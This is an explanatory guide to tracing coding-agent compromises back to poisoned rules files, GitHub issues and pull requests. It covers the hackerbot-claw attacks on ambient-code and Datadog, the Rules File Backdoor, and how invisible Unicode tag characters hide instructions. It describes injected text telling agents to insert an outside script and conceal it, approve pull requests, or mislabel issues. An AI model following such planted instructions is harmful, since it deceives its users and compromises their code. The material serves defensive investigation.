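# Tracing coding-agent compromises to poisoned repository files, issues and rules files

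## How text in a repository becomes an agent's action

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code project and can edit files, run commands or call other services. Widely used examples are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Much of what an agent reads, such as colleagues' files, strangers' bug reports and the documentation shipped with a library, comes from people other than its user. Sometimes one of those people plants an instruction there and the agent carries it out. It may copy private data to a public place, write a weakness into the code or delete files. Tracing such a compromise means working back from the harm to the planted text, and then to how that text got in, so an investigator has to know how text reaches the model.

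### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle in Claude Code.

The harness assembles an input from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished reply or a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the input and sends the whole input back. This repeats until the model returns a finished reply. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

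In Anthropic's example of a user asking an agent to fix failing tests, the agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The user named none of those files. The agent found them through the error output, so text from the project steered its next step. This happens in every ordinary session, even without an attacker.

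The model's input mostly grows as the agent works. Bolin notes that in Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence the agent read at its third step is still in the input at its fortieth. When the input gets too long, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. After that, the model no longer has the full text of earlier files and command output, though it may still act on what it took from them. Codex's replacement includes an encrypted item, which an investigator cannot read.

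### What enters the input without the user typing it

In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session, seven items load before the user types anything. They are the system prompt (the vendor's own instructions), notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, a description of the machine, the names of tools from MCP servers, short descriptions of packaged skills, the user's personal instruction file and the project's instruction file. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools for an outside service through the Model Context Protocol. Together the items total about 7,850 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, while the user's request is 45 tokens. These numbers are illustrative, but the imbalance is probably typical. The harness also adds the project's recent history, which includes other people's descriptions of their changes.

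As it works, the agent adds whatever it reads to its context. That can include source files and their comments, a README (the introductory file at the top of a project), search results, command output, web pages and replies from MCP servers. It can also include GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests that anyone with an account can file on most public projects.

The user sees little of the text that reaches the model. When Claude Code reads a file in the simulated session, the terminal shows only a line with the file's name, while 2,400 tokens of content go to the model. Command output is handled similarly, so a developer who watched the whole session can honestly report having seen nothing odd. Subagents, which the main agent starts for subtasks, hide even more because each has its own input and returns only its final summary. The planted text may therefore never have entered the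 main conversation.

### Rules files that load on their own

A rules file is a project file that an agent loads as standing guidance, for instance on coding style or how to run the tests. The table is based on 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI (*Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*), Cursor (*Rules*), GitHub (*Support for different types of custom instructions*) and Google (*Provide context with GEMINI.md files*).

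| Agent | Project files it loads | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md, files in .claude/rules/; AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | Loads files in the working directory and above it at launch; loads files in subdirectories when the agent works there |
| Codex | AGENTS.override.md or else AGENTS.md | Takes one file per directory, from the project's root down to the working directory; 32 KiB in total by default |
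| Cursor | Files in .cursor/rules/, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md; .cursorrules is a legacy format | Each rule has a type that decides when it applies |
| Copilot cloud agent | .github/copilot-instructions.md, files in .github/instructions/, and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md | Files in .github/instructions/ apply to particular paths |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | Joins all the files it finds and sends them with every prompt |

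Google scheduled Gemini CLI to stop serving individual accounts on 18 June 2026. Google's *An important update* directs those users to a successor, Antigravity CLI.

Which files are suspects depends on the tool, its version and the feature in use. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md directly in version 2.1.277, which *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal site, dates to 18 September 2026. A poisoned AGENTS.md that Claude Code would have skipped in August could therefore steer a session in the same project in October. Cursor's rules apply to its chat agent but not to its autocomplete, so they can't explain a bad line that came from autocomplete. In the VS Code editor, the user can choose between several agents, and the choice changes which instruction file applies, according to Microsoft's *Use custom instructions in VS Code*.

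Documentation doesn't always establish which instruction files an agent loads. GitHub's support table lists only AGENTS.md as an agent instruction file for Copilot CLI, its command-line product, while GitHub's guide to Copilot CLI also lists CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. Copilot CLI has a command that shows which files it found for the current session, which is better evidence than either page. Codex writes a log that investigators can use to check which files it loaded. Claude Code can log the same information, but only if someone has set up the logging beforehand.

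Coding agents also give rules files some authority. Codex labels each input message with a role that sets its weight, and it gives project instructions the same "user" role as the person's typed request. Claude Code likewise delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message. Anthropic says the model tries to follow the file but may not comply strictly, so a poisoned file could work in one session and fail in the next.

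### Git and GitHub in brief

Most software projects use Git to record changes, and GitHub is a service that hosts Git projects. A repository is a project together with its history of changes.

- A commit is a saved state of the project's files, with an author, a date and a message; its commit hash is an identifier computed from its content and history, which can still locate the commit after someone deletes the branch or tag that pointed to it.
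- A branch is a named line of work whose name moves forward with each new commit.
- A tag is a name that normally stays on one commit, often to mark a release.
- A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, whose owner can change it freely.
- A pull request is a proposal to bring commits from one branch or fork into another, with a page where people can review it.
- A workflow run is one execution of an automated job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, with its own log.

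Agents can run inside such workflows as well as on a developer's machine, sometimes with nobody watching.

### Prompt injection and its carrier

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker does not have to interact with the agent directly. Security writers often call this form indirect prompt injection, because the agent reads the text in a file, an issue or a web page.

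The technique works because instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Role labels indicate how much weight to give each part, but the model still has to determine whether a sentence in a bug report is information or an instruction. With a rules file there is little to determine, since the file is meant to contain instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the agent's trust in AGENTS.md as part of the design.

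The carrier is the file, issue, image or package that brought the injected instruction to the agent. Distinguishing the carrier from the instruction helps because one instruction can appear in several carriers, and a carrier is mostly harmless text.

### The five links of a trace

In an invented example, a developer at a bakery asks an agent for a contact page. The agent writes the page and reports that it is ready. Two weeks later, a colleague notices that the page loads a script from a web address nobody at the bakery recognises. A complete trace must identify five links: the harmful action, the tool call that performed it, the text that prompted the call, the carrier that held the text, and the entry route that brought the carrier to where the agent read it.

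The harmful action here is adding the line that loads the script. The line is still in the page, and Git history shows the first commit that contains it. (After a data leak, the investigator would check network logs or the public page where the data turned up.) The commit doesn't show who wrote the line, because an agent working on a developer's machine normally commits under the developer's name. Claude Code can credit itself in the commit message, but users can switch this off.

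To tie the line to the agent, the investigator needs the tool call that wrote it. The best record is the session transcript, which contains the prompts, the files the agent read, its tool calls and their results. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. If the transcript shows an edit that includes the script, the agent wrote it. If the edit is there without the script, a person, a build tool or another program added the script afterwards, and the investigator looks elsewhere. For an agent inside a GitHub workflow, the log of the workflow run may serve the same purpose.

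Finding the text that prompted the call is harder. Everything that entered the input before the edit is a candidate, so the list is long. At the bakery, one rules file contains a passage telling agents to put this script on every new page and to leave it out of their reports. The passage matches the edit very well, but the model might have copied the line from an older page that already had it. Rerunning the task with and without the passage is the way to tell. Local transcripts can also be incomplete, since Anthropic began storing each request's system prompt and tool list in them only with a change of 14 October 2026. The text that the model received may differ from the file on disk, because Claude Code strips certain comments out of CLAUDE.md when it loads the file automatically but leaves them in when the agent opens it like any other file.

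When the injected text is in a rules file, the relevant version is the one that was on disk during the session. A commit hash identifies that version if the file was in Git. Claude Code lets a CLAUDE.md file import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep, so CLAUDE.md itself may be clean while an imported file contains the injected text. If the text came from an issue or web page, its author can edit or delete it after the agent has read it.

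In this case, the passage came in through a pull request from a stranger's fork, described as a tidy-up of the style guide, which the developer merged a month earlier. Git history shows when the passage arrived, and the pull request page shows which account proposed it and which account accepted it. The page is better evidence than the author name in the commit, which anyone can set to anything. If someone has removed the originals, GH Archive, an independent public store of GitHub's event stream, may still have a record. In other cases, a developer could have copied the file from a forum, or a thief could have added it with a stolen access token. In March 2026, Cursor also let users import rules from someone else's GitHub repository and kept them synced, so a later change there would arrive with no further decision by the user.

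An investigator can trace the links in any order. If the transcript is gone, a search of the rules files might still turn up the poisoned passage, though the steps between it and the agent's action would be missing. Stopping before reaching the source can leave the cause in place. If the bakery deletes the script but leaves the rules file alone, the next page will probably have the script too.

### Demonstrations and incidents

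A demonstration is an attack staged by researchers, who know the carrier because they made it, while an incident is an attack that others had to trace. The attack on the bakery copies a demonstration called the Rules File Backdoor, in which Karliner planted hidden text in a rules file (*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, 2025).

NVIDIA's security team staged another attack using a malicious code library. When the library ran inside a Codex environment, it created an AGENTS.md file in the project. The developer in the scenario asked only for a change of greeting, but Codex followed the new file and also added a five-minute delay to the program. This shows that the attack can work on one agent in one set-up, but not how often it would succeed. NVIDIA concedes that its attacker already had code running in the project through the library, and OpenAI replied that the attack adds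 no significant risk beyond that.

Neither demonstration tested whether an investigator could trace the harm back to its source. The NVIDIA team worked forward from the entry route to the harm and knew every link in advance. Nobody had to find the file that carried the attack among several hundred others, consider whether the delay was a developer's own mistake, or notice that the AGENTS.md file was in no commit, and no evidence had been lost in the meantime. Researchers could test this by giving the altered project and its logs to colleagues who had not seen the set-up and asking them what happened.

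Investigators start with the harm and often do not know at first that an agent was involved. They traced the Cline compromise from a rogue software package back to the title of a GitHub issue, and the Amazon Q compromise from a released extension back to a commit. In cases like these, the attacker may have had time to delete evidence.

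## Securing the record of what the agent read and did

Attackers delete evidence, but much of it is also lost through routine deletion and cleanup. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, GitHub deletes workflow logs after 90, and a developer who cleans up the project after a scare can remove the poisoned file within minutes. An investigator should therefore copy the records before trying to interpret them. The table mostly lists records in the order they are likely to disappear.

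| Order | Record | What it shows | What it omits | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session transcript on the developer's machine | Prompts, file contents and command output the agent took in, and its tool calls | Anything outside the session, and whole sessions if someone has switched saving off | Claude Code: 30 days. Cursor: no clear period |
| 2 | Workflow run log, and job summary (a page the job writes about itself) | Which code the job fetched, which steps ran, and when | Most of the agent's own output, unless the workflow prints it | 90 days |
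| 3 | GitHub audit log (an organisation's record of actions on GitHub) | Changes on GitHub, such as a new branch | What a program did on the machine that ran the job | Outside the 90-day setting for workflows |
| 4 | Files on disk | The exact text, including files in no commit | Whether the agent loaded them | Until someone changes them |
| 5 | Network logs | Which servers a machine contacted, and when | The content of encrypted traffic | Whatever the organisation has set |

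Files on disk come fourth because Git already holds most of them. A file in no commit, such as the AGENTS.md that the malicious library in NVIDIA's example created, may have no second copy, so the investigator should copy it along with the transcripts.

### Transcripts on the developer's machine

Claude Code keeps its transcripts in the .claude folder in the user's home directory. According to Anthropic, a transcript can hold the instruction files that Claude Code loaded as well as the messages and tool results, so it is better evidence of what the model received than the CLAUDE.md now on disk. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, a set of unofficial notes, lists a timestamp, a link to the previous message, the working directory, the Git branch and the Claude Code version for each line. Investigators can use the links to rebuild the order of events, and the version number to help determine which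 instruction files Claude Code would have looked for.

The 30-day retention period has exceptions. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code by default keeps the transcripts of sessions that the user started or last continued in the desktop app, whatever their age. A user can also shorten the period to one day, run a command that purges a project's transcripts, or set a variable that stops Claude Code from writing them at all, so a missing transcript is not by itself evidence of tampering. The clean-up also seems to run during ordinary sessions, so opening Claude Code on day 31 to look around could delete the session under investigation. Copying the whole folder first avoids that.

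Only the operating system's file permissions protect the transcript files, so any program running under the developer's account, including the agent, could have altered them before the investigator copied them. A checksum, a short value computed from a file's content, can show only whether the copy has changed since the checksum was recorded. Access to the copy also needs to be restricted, because if the agent read a file of passwords, the transcript contains them.

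Anthropic also keeps data from these sessions. Its *Data usage* page lists a retention period of 30 days for business customers and for individuals who don't allow training on their data, and five years for individuals who do. Enterprise customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing.

It is less clear where Cursor keeps its records and for how long. Erick, a user on Cursor's forum, cites its documentation as saying that chat history is stored in a database on the user's machine. A reply to sl11 in another thread there, *LOST All my chat history*, points to a separate folder of agent transcripts. It adds that after a crash the sidebar can lose track of conversations that are still on the disk, so an empty chat list doesn't prove that the record is gone. But the user who started *Chat history gone after PC restart* found that a conversation's folder was still there while that day's transcript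 files were missing. These threads give no fixed retention period like Claude Code's, so it is sensible to copy both the database and the transcript folder before restarting the machine. Restarting is also a risk with Claude Code, which puts helper scripts and drafts in a temporary folder that the operating system may clear.

### What GitHub keeps

GitHub keeps workflow run logs for 90 days by default, according to its *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*. Public repositories can't extend this period, but private ones can extend it to up to 400 days. An extension made after an attack applies only to later runs, so someone has to download the logs of the attack before they expire.

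A recent GitHub change has made it more urgent to export workflow records. GitHub used to keep the entry for each workflow run for more than 400 days, so an investigator could still see that a job had run after its log had expired. Since 1 October 2026, the entries have followed the same retention setting as the logs, as announced in *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026). The announcement advises projects to export anything they need for longer.

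A run log contains what the job's steps printed, and, as GitHub explains, those steps also write the job summary. Either can leave out most of what an agent did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, when someone mentions Claude in a comment, the results of Anthropic's action (a packaged step that runs Claude Code inside a workflow) appear as a comment on the same issue or pull request. When the workflow supplies the prompt, the results go to the run log by default. The log leaves out the full stream of messages and tool results unless the project turns on an option that is off by default for security reasons.

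The audit log records what changed on GitHub itself. The workflow retention setting does not apply to it, so its entries may not last 90 days, and exporting them early is the safe choice. Outside researchers normally can't see an organisation's audit log, which limits what they can establish about an incident there.

### Files and network traffic

The machine that ran a workflow job has usually gone by the time anyone investigates, so investigators have to rebuild its files from the commit that the job fetched. The files the agent saw also depend on the version of its software. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, from version 1.0.74 Anthropic's action restores the .claude folder and a tool configuration file from the base branch (the project branch that the pull request would change) before Claude Code starts. For those versions, a log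 line showing that the job fetched a stranger's fork does not prove that the agent saw the fork's copy of those files. Other fixes may also affect what the agent saw. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) reported a vulnerability that could have let an attacker compromise any repository using the Claude workflow, and noted that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations involved.

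Network logs are useful mainly when a leak went to an unfamiliar address. Claude Code encrypts its traffic to and from Anthropic, so the logs can show that a session took place but not its prompts or replies. A leak through GitHub is hard to tell from a developer's ordinary work, and one version of the tampered Trivy editor extension included instructions for agents to send their findings that way.

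### The review agent at ambient-code

Between late February and early March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of public projects through their automated workflows. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of its attacks made a workflow run the attacker's commands directly, without involving a language model, but in two places it tried to persuade an agent instead.

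Copies of GitHub records should also exist outside GitHub, as a case in *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) shows. Sharma wrote this early account for StepSecurity, a company that sells monitoring for GitHub workflows. At Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, the attacker stole an access token and used it to make the repository private and delete its releases. When Sharma first looked, the run history and pull requests were gone, so he had to work from a cached Google result that listed one workflow run, a commit and the account that triggered the run.

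The project ambient-code/platform used Claude Code to review incoming pull requests. In pull request 732, an attacker replaced 109 lines of documentation in CLAUDE.md with instructions for the reviewing agent to add a comment to the README, commit and push that change, and post a review approving the pull request. The workflow started on the pull_request_target trigger, which gives a job the project's own permissions and secrets, and then fetched the code from the attacker's fork. Another setting let any GitHub user start the agent. The run log contains a warning about that setting, which the workflow printed before continuing.

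The log lines that Sharma reproduces begin at 05:26:40 UTC on 28 February. They show that the repository to fetch was the attacker's fork, hackerbot-claw/platform, rather than the project's own ambient-code/platform, and that the branch name was two emoji, a robot and a lobster. Two seconds later the log records the Git command that checks out this branch, and at 05:26:43 Git reports the switch. These lines prove that the fork's files, including the altered CLAUDE.md, were on the machine where the agent was about to work, but not that the model received CLAUDE.md. They identify the code only by branch name, so a complete record also needs the commit hash.

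The workflow's prompt told Claude to read CLAUDE.md. The project had left full output switched off, so the run log did not include Claude's reasoning, but according to Sharma, the job summary recorded every tool call and file read, along with the reasoning Claude wrote between them.

According to *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis for the security company Pillar, pull request 733 came 12 minutes after the first. This time the attacker disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. The job summary shows that the altered CLAUDE.md entered the agent's context first, followed by five legitimate files from the project's .claude folder. Claude then read the changes in the pull request and wrote that the CLAUDE.md in its context was "the new, malicious version from this PR". It posted a review warning the maintainers not to merge. The run took 14 tool calls and 89 seconds, and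 cost $0.39.

Those 14 calls are the most useful part of the record because they establish that the planted text reached the model and show what the model had read before it objected. In Sharma's account, Claude only read material and posted one review during the run. It didn't edit the README or commit anything, which fits the review's statement that it had not followed the instructions. The workflow would have prevented Claude from carrying out most of those instructions anyway. It limited Claude's shell commands to viewing pull requests, listing issues and posting comments, so Claude couldn't have changed a file or pushed a commit even if it had followed CLAUDE.md. Claude could probably have posted the false approval requested in pull request 732, because commenting was allowed, and its refusal seems to have been the only obstacle.

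Public projects can keep logs for at most 90 days, so the originals should have expired by the end of May 2026, and Sharma's copies are probably the best public record left. A similar attack today might leave a less detailed record. The developer danielorbach, explaining a fix to another project's workflow, notes that version 1.0.65 of Anthropic's action turned the summary report off by default and that version 1.0.66 removed the details of denied permissions from the output. A project that wants the report has to turn it back on before an attack happens.

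### Two issues and a filename at Datadog

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had been a target the day before, and its staff could see records that Sharma could not. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two separate attacks on 27 February.

hackerbot-claw filed issues 47021 and 47024 in the datadog-agent repository at about 07:28 and 07:42 UTC. Each new issue there starts a workflow in which Claude reads the issue and assigns it to a team. In issue 47021, the attacker asked the agent to put a label advertising hackerbot-claw on every open issue and to write a short story about hackerbot-claw in the explanation field, which the workflow sends to the company's Slack. In issue 47024, the attacker asked for a similar story and a new line in CODEOWNERS, the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing changes. The line would have gained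 the attacker nothing because it didn't name a valid user. Both issues referred to particular instructions in the workflow's prompt, which suggests that the attacker had studied this agent and written the issues for it.

The output of the two jobs contains Claude's replies. In one, Claude describes the issue as "attempting to manipulate me into bulk-labeling all issues", and in the other it reports an injection attempt "which I ignored per instructions". The first reply is more useful to an investigator because it links the issue to the model's input. Bulk labelling was a detail of the planted text, and Claude could hardly have named it without having read that text. The reply is only the agent's own account of its refusal, but an investigator can easily check the open issues for the label that an obedient agent would have added.

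The other attack, about two hours earlier, had succeeded. In a different repository, datadog-iac-scanner, a workflow inserted the names of changed files into a shell command. The attacker opened a pull request containing a file whose name was a command to download and run a script. Datadog's detection system, which uses language models to screen pull requests, raised an alert within about half a minute. The command failed at 05:26, but a second pull request got it to run at 05:44.

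Datadog's engineers then knew that a stranger had run code with a token that could write to the repository, but the run log didn't show what the stranger had done with the token. GitHub's audit logs showed one new branch, with the robot and lobster as its name, and one harmless commit. The attacker got no further because the organisation's rules require a pull request for changes to the main branch and restrict changes to tags. GitHub's audit logs don't record what a script reads on the machine where it runs, so the engineers considered which secrets the job could have reached and concluded that no critical ones had been at risk.

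The timestamps also distinguish the two attacks. The triage agent can't have made the commit, which arrived in another repository at 05:46:45, more than an hour and a half before the first issue. An investigator who had only the strange branch and the two injection attempts, all from one account on one day, could easily have blamed the agent.

### What the agent's own explanation is worth

In both cases the agent wrote a clear account of what it had seen and why it refused. Such an account is testimony, generated in the same way as the rest of the model's output, and it may omit what influenced the model or give a reason that only sounds right. Some claims, such as having made no commits, can be checked against other records. Claims about reasons and motives are the hardest to check.

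Claude's review at ambient-code said the attacker had picked the emoji branch name to hide the purpose of the pull request, and Sharma repeats this among his own findings. But the same robot and lobster emoji appear in the branch name at Datadog, in the title of issue 47021 and in the name of a branch used against Trivy, so they look more like a signature than an attempt to hide anything. Claude was reviewing a single pull request and had no way to see the others.

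An injection can also target the agent's explanation of what it did. Issue 47021 contained instructions for what the agent should write in the field that goes to Slack, including a high confidence rating and a statement that a test was complete. If the agent had obeyed, Datadog's staff would have read the attacker's words as the agent's report. A calm or plausible explanation from an agent under suspicion is therefore weak evidence until the tool calls confirm it.

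The same caution applies when an agent has done harm and attributes the harm to a file. The investigator can use its statement to choose which passage to leave out when rerunning the task. A recorded refusal is also limited evidence, since published success rates, some of them cited by Hamsen and colleagues, show that models that resist most injections still follow some.

### Gaps in the timing

Without audit logs, Sharma relied partly on timing. In the Datadog scanner's log, he found a decoding error followed by a pause of about two and a half minutes, and judged that the attacker's script had probably run. The audit logs later confirmed this. In the case of Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent, where the attacker hid a command in a branch name, he found a pause of 2 minutes 38 seconds in a step that should take milliseconds. He again judged execution likely, but Cohen calls it unconfirmed.

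A pause like that is suggestive at most. A download that hangs and then times out would also take minutes, and a slow machine might too. Comparing the step with the same step in earlier runs would rule out some of these explanations. The Microsoft log contains stronger evidence. The next workflow failed after finding other text in place of the branch name, which Sharma identifies as the output of the attacker's download command. A slow machine wouldn't produce that output, so it is fair evidence that the shell ran the command in the branch name. It doesn't show what the downloaded script did, or whether it ran at all.

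Error messages can be as ambiguous as pauses. The decoding error in Datadog's log also appears in the log of RustPython, another target, where Sharma takes it to mean that the attack broke down.

The account's claim to be an autonomous agent is also testimony, and Cohen uses timing to investigate who was behind it. The first push to a fork came eleven seconds after the fork was created, which suggests automation. But someone started 10 of the 69 runs of the profile's own workflow by hand, and the activity clustered at certain hours of the day, though Cohen concedes that the hours are weak evidence. He concludes that a person chose the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks, although his summary also calls it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously.

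### Where the accounts disagree

| | Sharma (StepSecurity) | Cohen (Pillar) | Hamsen and colleagues (Datadog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 February to 2 March | 37 hours from 27 February | 27 February to 2 March |
| Repositories | At least 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Activity | More than 12 pull requests | No total | 16 pull requests, 2 issues, 8 comments |
| Successful attacks | 4, 5 or 6 | 5 | 1, in its own repositories |
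| Time to Datadog's fix | Within 9 hours | 12 hours 37 minutes | About 11 hours, from its timeline |

Some of these differences come from what each author counted. Cohen leaves out RustPython, which hackerbot-claw attacked on 2 March, and his 37 hours end before that attack. Neither he nor Sharma counts datadog-agent as a target. Cohen describes the two issues there as decoys, probably for reconnaissance, but the text Datadog later published shows they were injection attempts. Datadog's totals are likely the most complete, because its team took them from the account's activity log, which GitHub's API still returned after the account was gone.

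Sharma gives three figures for successful attacks in the same article (four, five and six). His closing list has three projects where code certainly ran (awesome-go, akri and Trivy), two where it probably did (Microsoft and Datadog) and a partial case at RustPython. The first two groups make five, and RustPython makes six. The four may be left over from an earlier version, since he updated the article as news came in. Datadog's own report confirms that code ran in its case, so the best count is four confirmed, with Microsoft probable and RustPython partial.

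The time to Datadog's fix is harder to reconcile. In Datadog's timeline, the first malicious pull request opened at 05:26:25 and the fix merged at 16:28:00, which is 11 hours, 1 minute and 35 seconds later. Sharma and Cohen may have measured between different events, but neither explains his method. Their figures for Claude's response time at ambient-code, 89 seconds in Sharma and 82 in Cohen, may not conflict, because Sharma gives the length of the whole review of pull request 733, while Cohen gives the time Claude took to identify the injection in the first attempt.

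## Finding hidden instructions in rules files

Anyone who opened the altered CLAUDE.md at ambient-code could read what the attacker wanted the agent to do. A malicious rules file can also look harmless when opened. The best-known example is the Rules File Backdoor, which Pillar published in March 2025 and which is the attack behind the bakery example.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Karliner created a rules file in Cursor's .cursor/rules folder. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, its visible text contained an instruction to follow HTML5 best practices. Invisible characters in the same file contained instructions to add a script from an outside address to the end of every file and not to mention the script in replies, along with a claim that company policy required the script to secure the project.

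Karliner then used Cursor's agent mode, in which the model edits files itself, and asked for a simple HTML-only page. The agent included the script in the page and didn't mention it in its reply. The same attack worked in GitHub Copilot. Karliner published a video of each run but named no model and gave no success rate. The videos show that the attack worked at least once on each product in early 2025, which is little evidence of how often it would work or whether newer models would follow the same text.

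The script was an ordinary visible line in the finished page. The tool call that wrote the page must have contained it, so a transcript that keeps full tool calls would show it. Karliner writes that the script leaves no trace in the chat history or coding logs. That is fair for the chat, because the hidden text told the agent what to leave out, but it is too strong for the logs.

A rules file can therefore contain hidden instructions even when the chat history looks clean. An examiner who reads only the replies could go through weeks of sessions without finding anything odd, so it is better to compare each reply with the edits made in the same session. Agents rarely describe every line they write, so an omission alone is weak evidence. But if an edit adds an outside address that nobody asked for, and the reply describes the edit as a plain web page, that is a good reason to examine the rules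 files.

### Characters that take up no space

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by digits in base 16. For example, the letter A is U+0041. Some code points have no shape of their own and only affect how the characters around them appear. Attackers have used three groups of these.

| Group | Code points | Ordinary use | Use for hiding |
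|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B, U+200C, U+200D, U+FEFF | Joining emoji, Persian spelling, marking where a word may break or a file begins | A code made of invisible signs, or a break inside a word that defeats a text search |
| Direction marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English | Text that appears on screen in a different order from the one in the file |
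| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Invisible English, with one tag character for each letter |

Tag characters are the most convenient for an attacker because they mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation one for one. The Embrace The Red security blog post *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic's models and many others interpret tag characters as instructions. In 2025, when the post appeared, OpenAI was the only vendor its author knew of that blocked the attack in the model or its API. The hidden instructions worked less reliably than ordinary text, and the latest Claude models at the time sometimes refused to follow them.

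Karliner's post doesn't make clear which group of invisible characters carried his instructions. It names zero-width joiners and direction marks, but its references include material on tag characters, so an examiner should look for all three. The title of one reference also ends with hidden tag characters that spell out a harmless request for some evil emoji and a joke about getting hacked. They probably came along when someone copied the title from the cited page. If a security company can copy invisible text into its own article on the subject, a developer can easily do the same with a rules file from a forum.

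Most editors don't show hidden characters because their fonts have no shapes for them. A diff, which compares two versions of a file line by line, doesn't show them either. In a new file, nothing marks the hidden text. If someone adds hidden characters to an existing line, the diff marks the line as changed, but both versions look identical, and a reviewer could easily dismiss this as a change in spacing. Karliner found that the characters were also invisible on GitHub's pull request pages, where volunteers approve new rules for shared collections.

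### Examining the bytes

The examiner needs the file itself, because a screenshot doesn't capture invisible characters and text copied from a web page may have lost or gained some.

Suppose a rules file contains the single line "Use tabs." The line has nine visible characters, which should take nine bytes, but the computer reports 21 bytes before the line ending. A program that prints the code points gives this:

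| Position | Code point | Bytes | On screen | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | U+0055 to U+002E | One each | Use tabs. | Use tabs. |
| 10 | U+E0074 | F3 A0 81 B4 | Nothing | t |
| 11 | U+E0065 | F3 A0 81 A5 | Nothing | e |
| 12 | U+E0061 | F3 A0 81 A1 | Nothing | a |

Subtracting E0000 from the last three code points leaves 74, 65 and 61, the ordinary codes for t, e and a. A person reading the file therefore sees only "Use tabs.", but a model also receives the word "tea" after it.

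A real rules file has thousands of characters, so examiners check it with a short script. The safest approach is to define the characters the file should contain and list every other character with its line and position. For an English file, the expected set might be the characters on a standard keyboard plus a few accented letters. Searching for known bad characters is less safe because it misses any that the examiner didn't think of.

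Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign*, an analysis of a malware campaign from May 2026, includes a sample scan of the second kind. It searches for the four zero-width characters in .cursorrules and in files ending in .md. It would miss tag characters and direction marks, skip Cursor rules files ending in .mdc, and flag every emoji that contains a zero-width joiner. An empty result would not show that a file like the one in the example above is safe.

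Listing every unexpected character also catches look-alike letters, which a search for invisible characters misses. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, showed how an attacker could replace one letter of a web address with a nearly identical letter from another alphabet, so the link leads elsewhere. He discusses the problem in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), and heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* reports that his remedy is an automated check in the project's builds. In a rules file, the same swap could send an agent to the wrong download page.

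Most unexpected characters are harmless, and the surrounding text is usually enough to tell. A joiner (U+200D) between the emoji for a woman and a laptop combines them into a single picture of a woman at a computer. Persian uses U+200C inside ordinary words, and some Windows programs put U+FEFF at the very start of a file. Direction marks belong next to Hebrew or Arabic. Tag characters are legitimate straight after a black flag emoji, where they select the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. None of these characters has a normal purpose in the middle of an English sentence, although a single stray zero-width space is probably left over from a web page.

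If a long run of invisible characters consists of tag characters, the subtraction above decodes it. If it consists of two zero-width characters in varying order, the examiner can try reading them as zeros and ones that encode ordinary text. A run that resists decoding still suggests that someone hid something, but the model may not have been able to read it. The visible text near the run may help, especially a sentence that refers to text nobody can see. Embrace The Red's test file had a short visible phrase that directed the model to the hidden part and made the attack more reliable.

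Decoding the hidden text is safer with a plain script, because a coding agent asked to explain the file would also read the injected text. Invisible characters can also conceal program code instead of instructions, and the computer can run that code without any language model reading it. The security vendor Knostic describes this technique in GlassWorm, a campaign discovered in October 2025 that affected at least 35,800 installations.

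### Dating the passage

The examiner next needs to find out when the passage was added and who added it. Git's blame command lists the last commit that changed each line of a file, which might not be the commit that added the passage. At the bakery, if a colleague reformatted the style guide a week after the stranger's pull request, blame would list the colleague. Running the scan on every version of the file is more reliable. The commit that added the passage is the one that produced the oldest version in the latest unbroken run of versions that the scan flags. If the passage is readable, Git can also search the history for commits that added or removed a given phrase.

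Git can follow a file through most renames, but a passage may have moved from one file to another, for instance from .cursorrules to AGENTS.md when a team changed tools. The commit that moved it then looks like the passage's origin. An examiner who finds that the passage first appears in a large commit with many other files should search the rest of the project's history for the same words.

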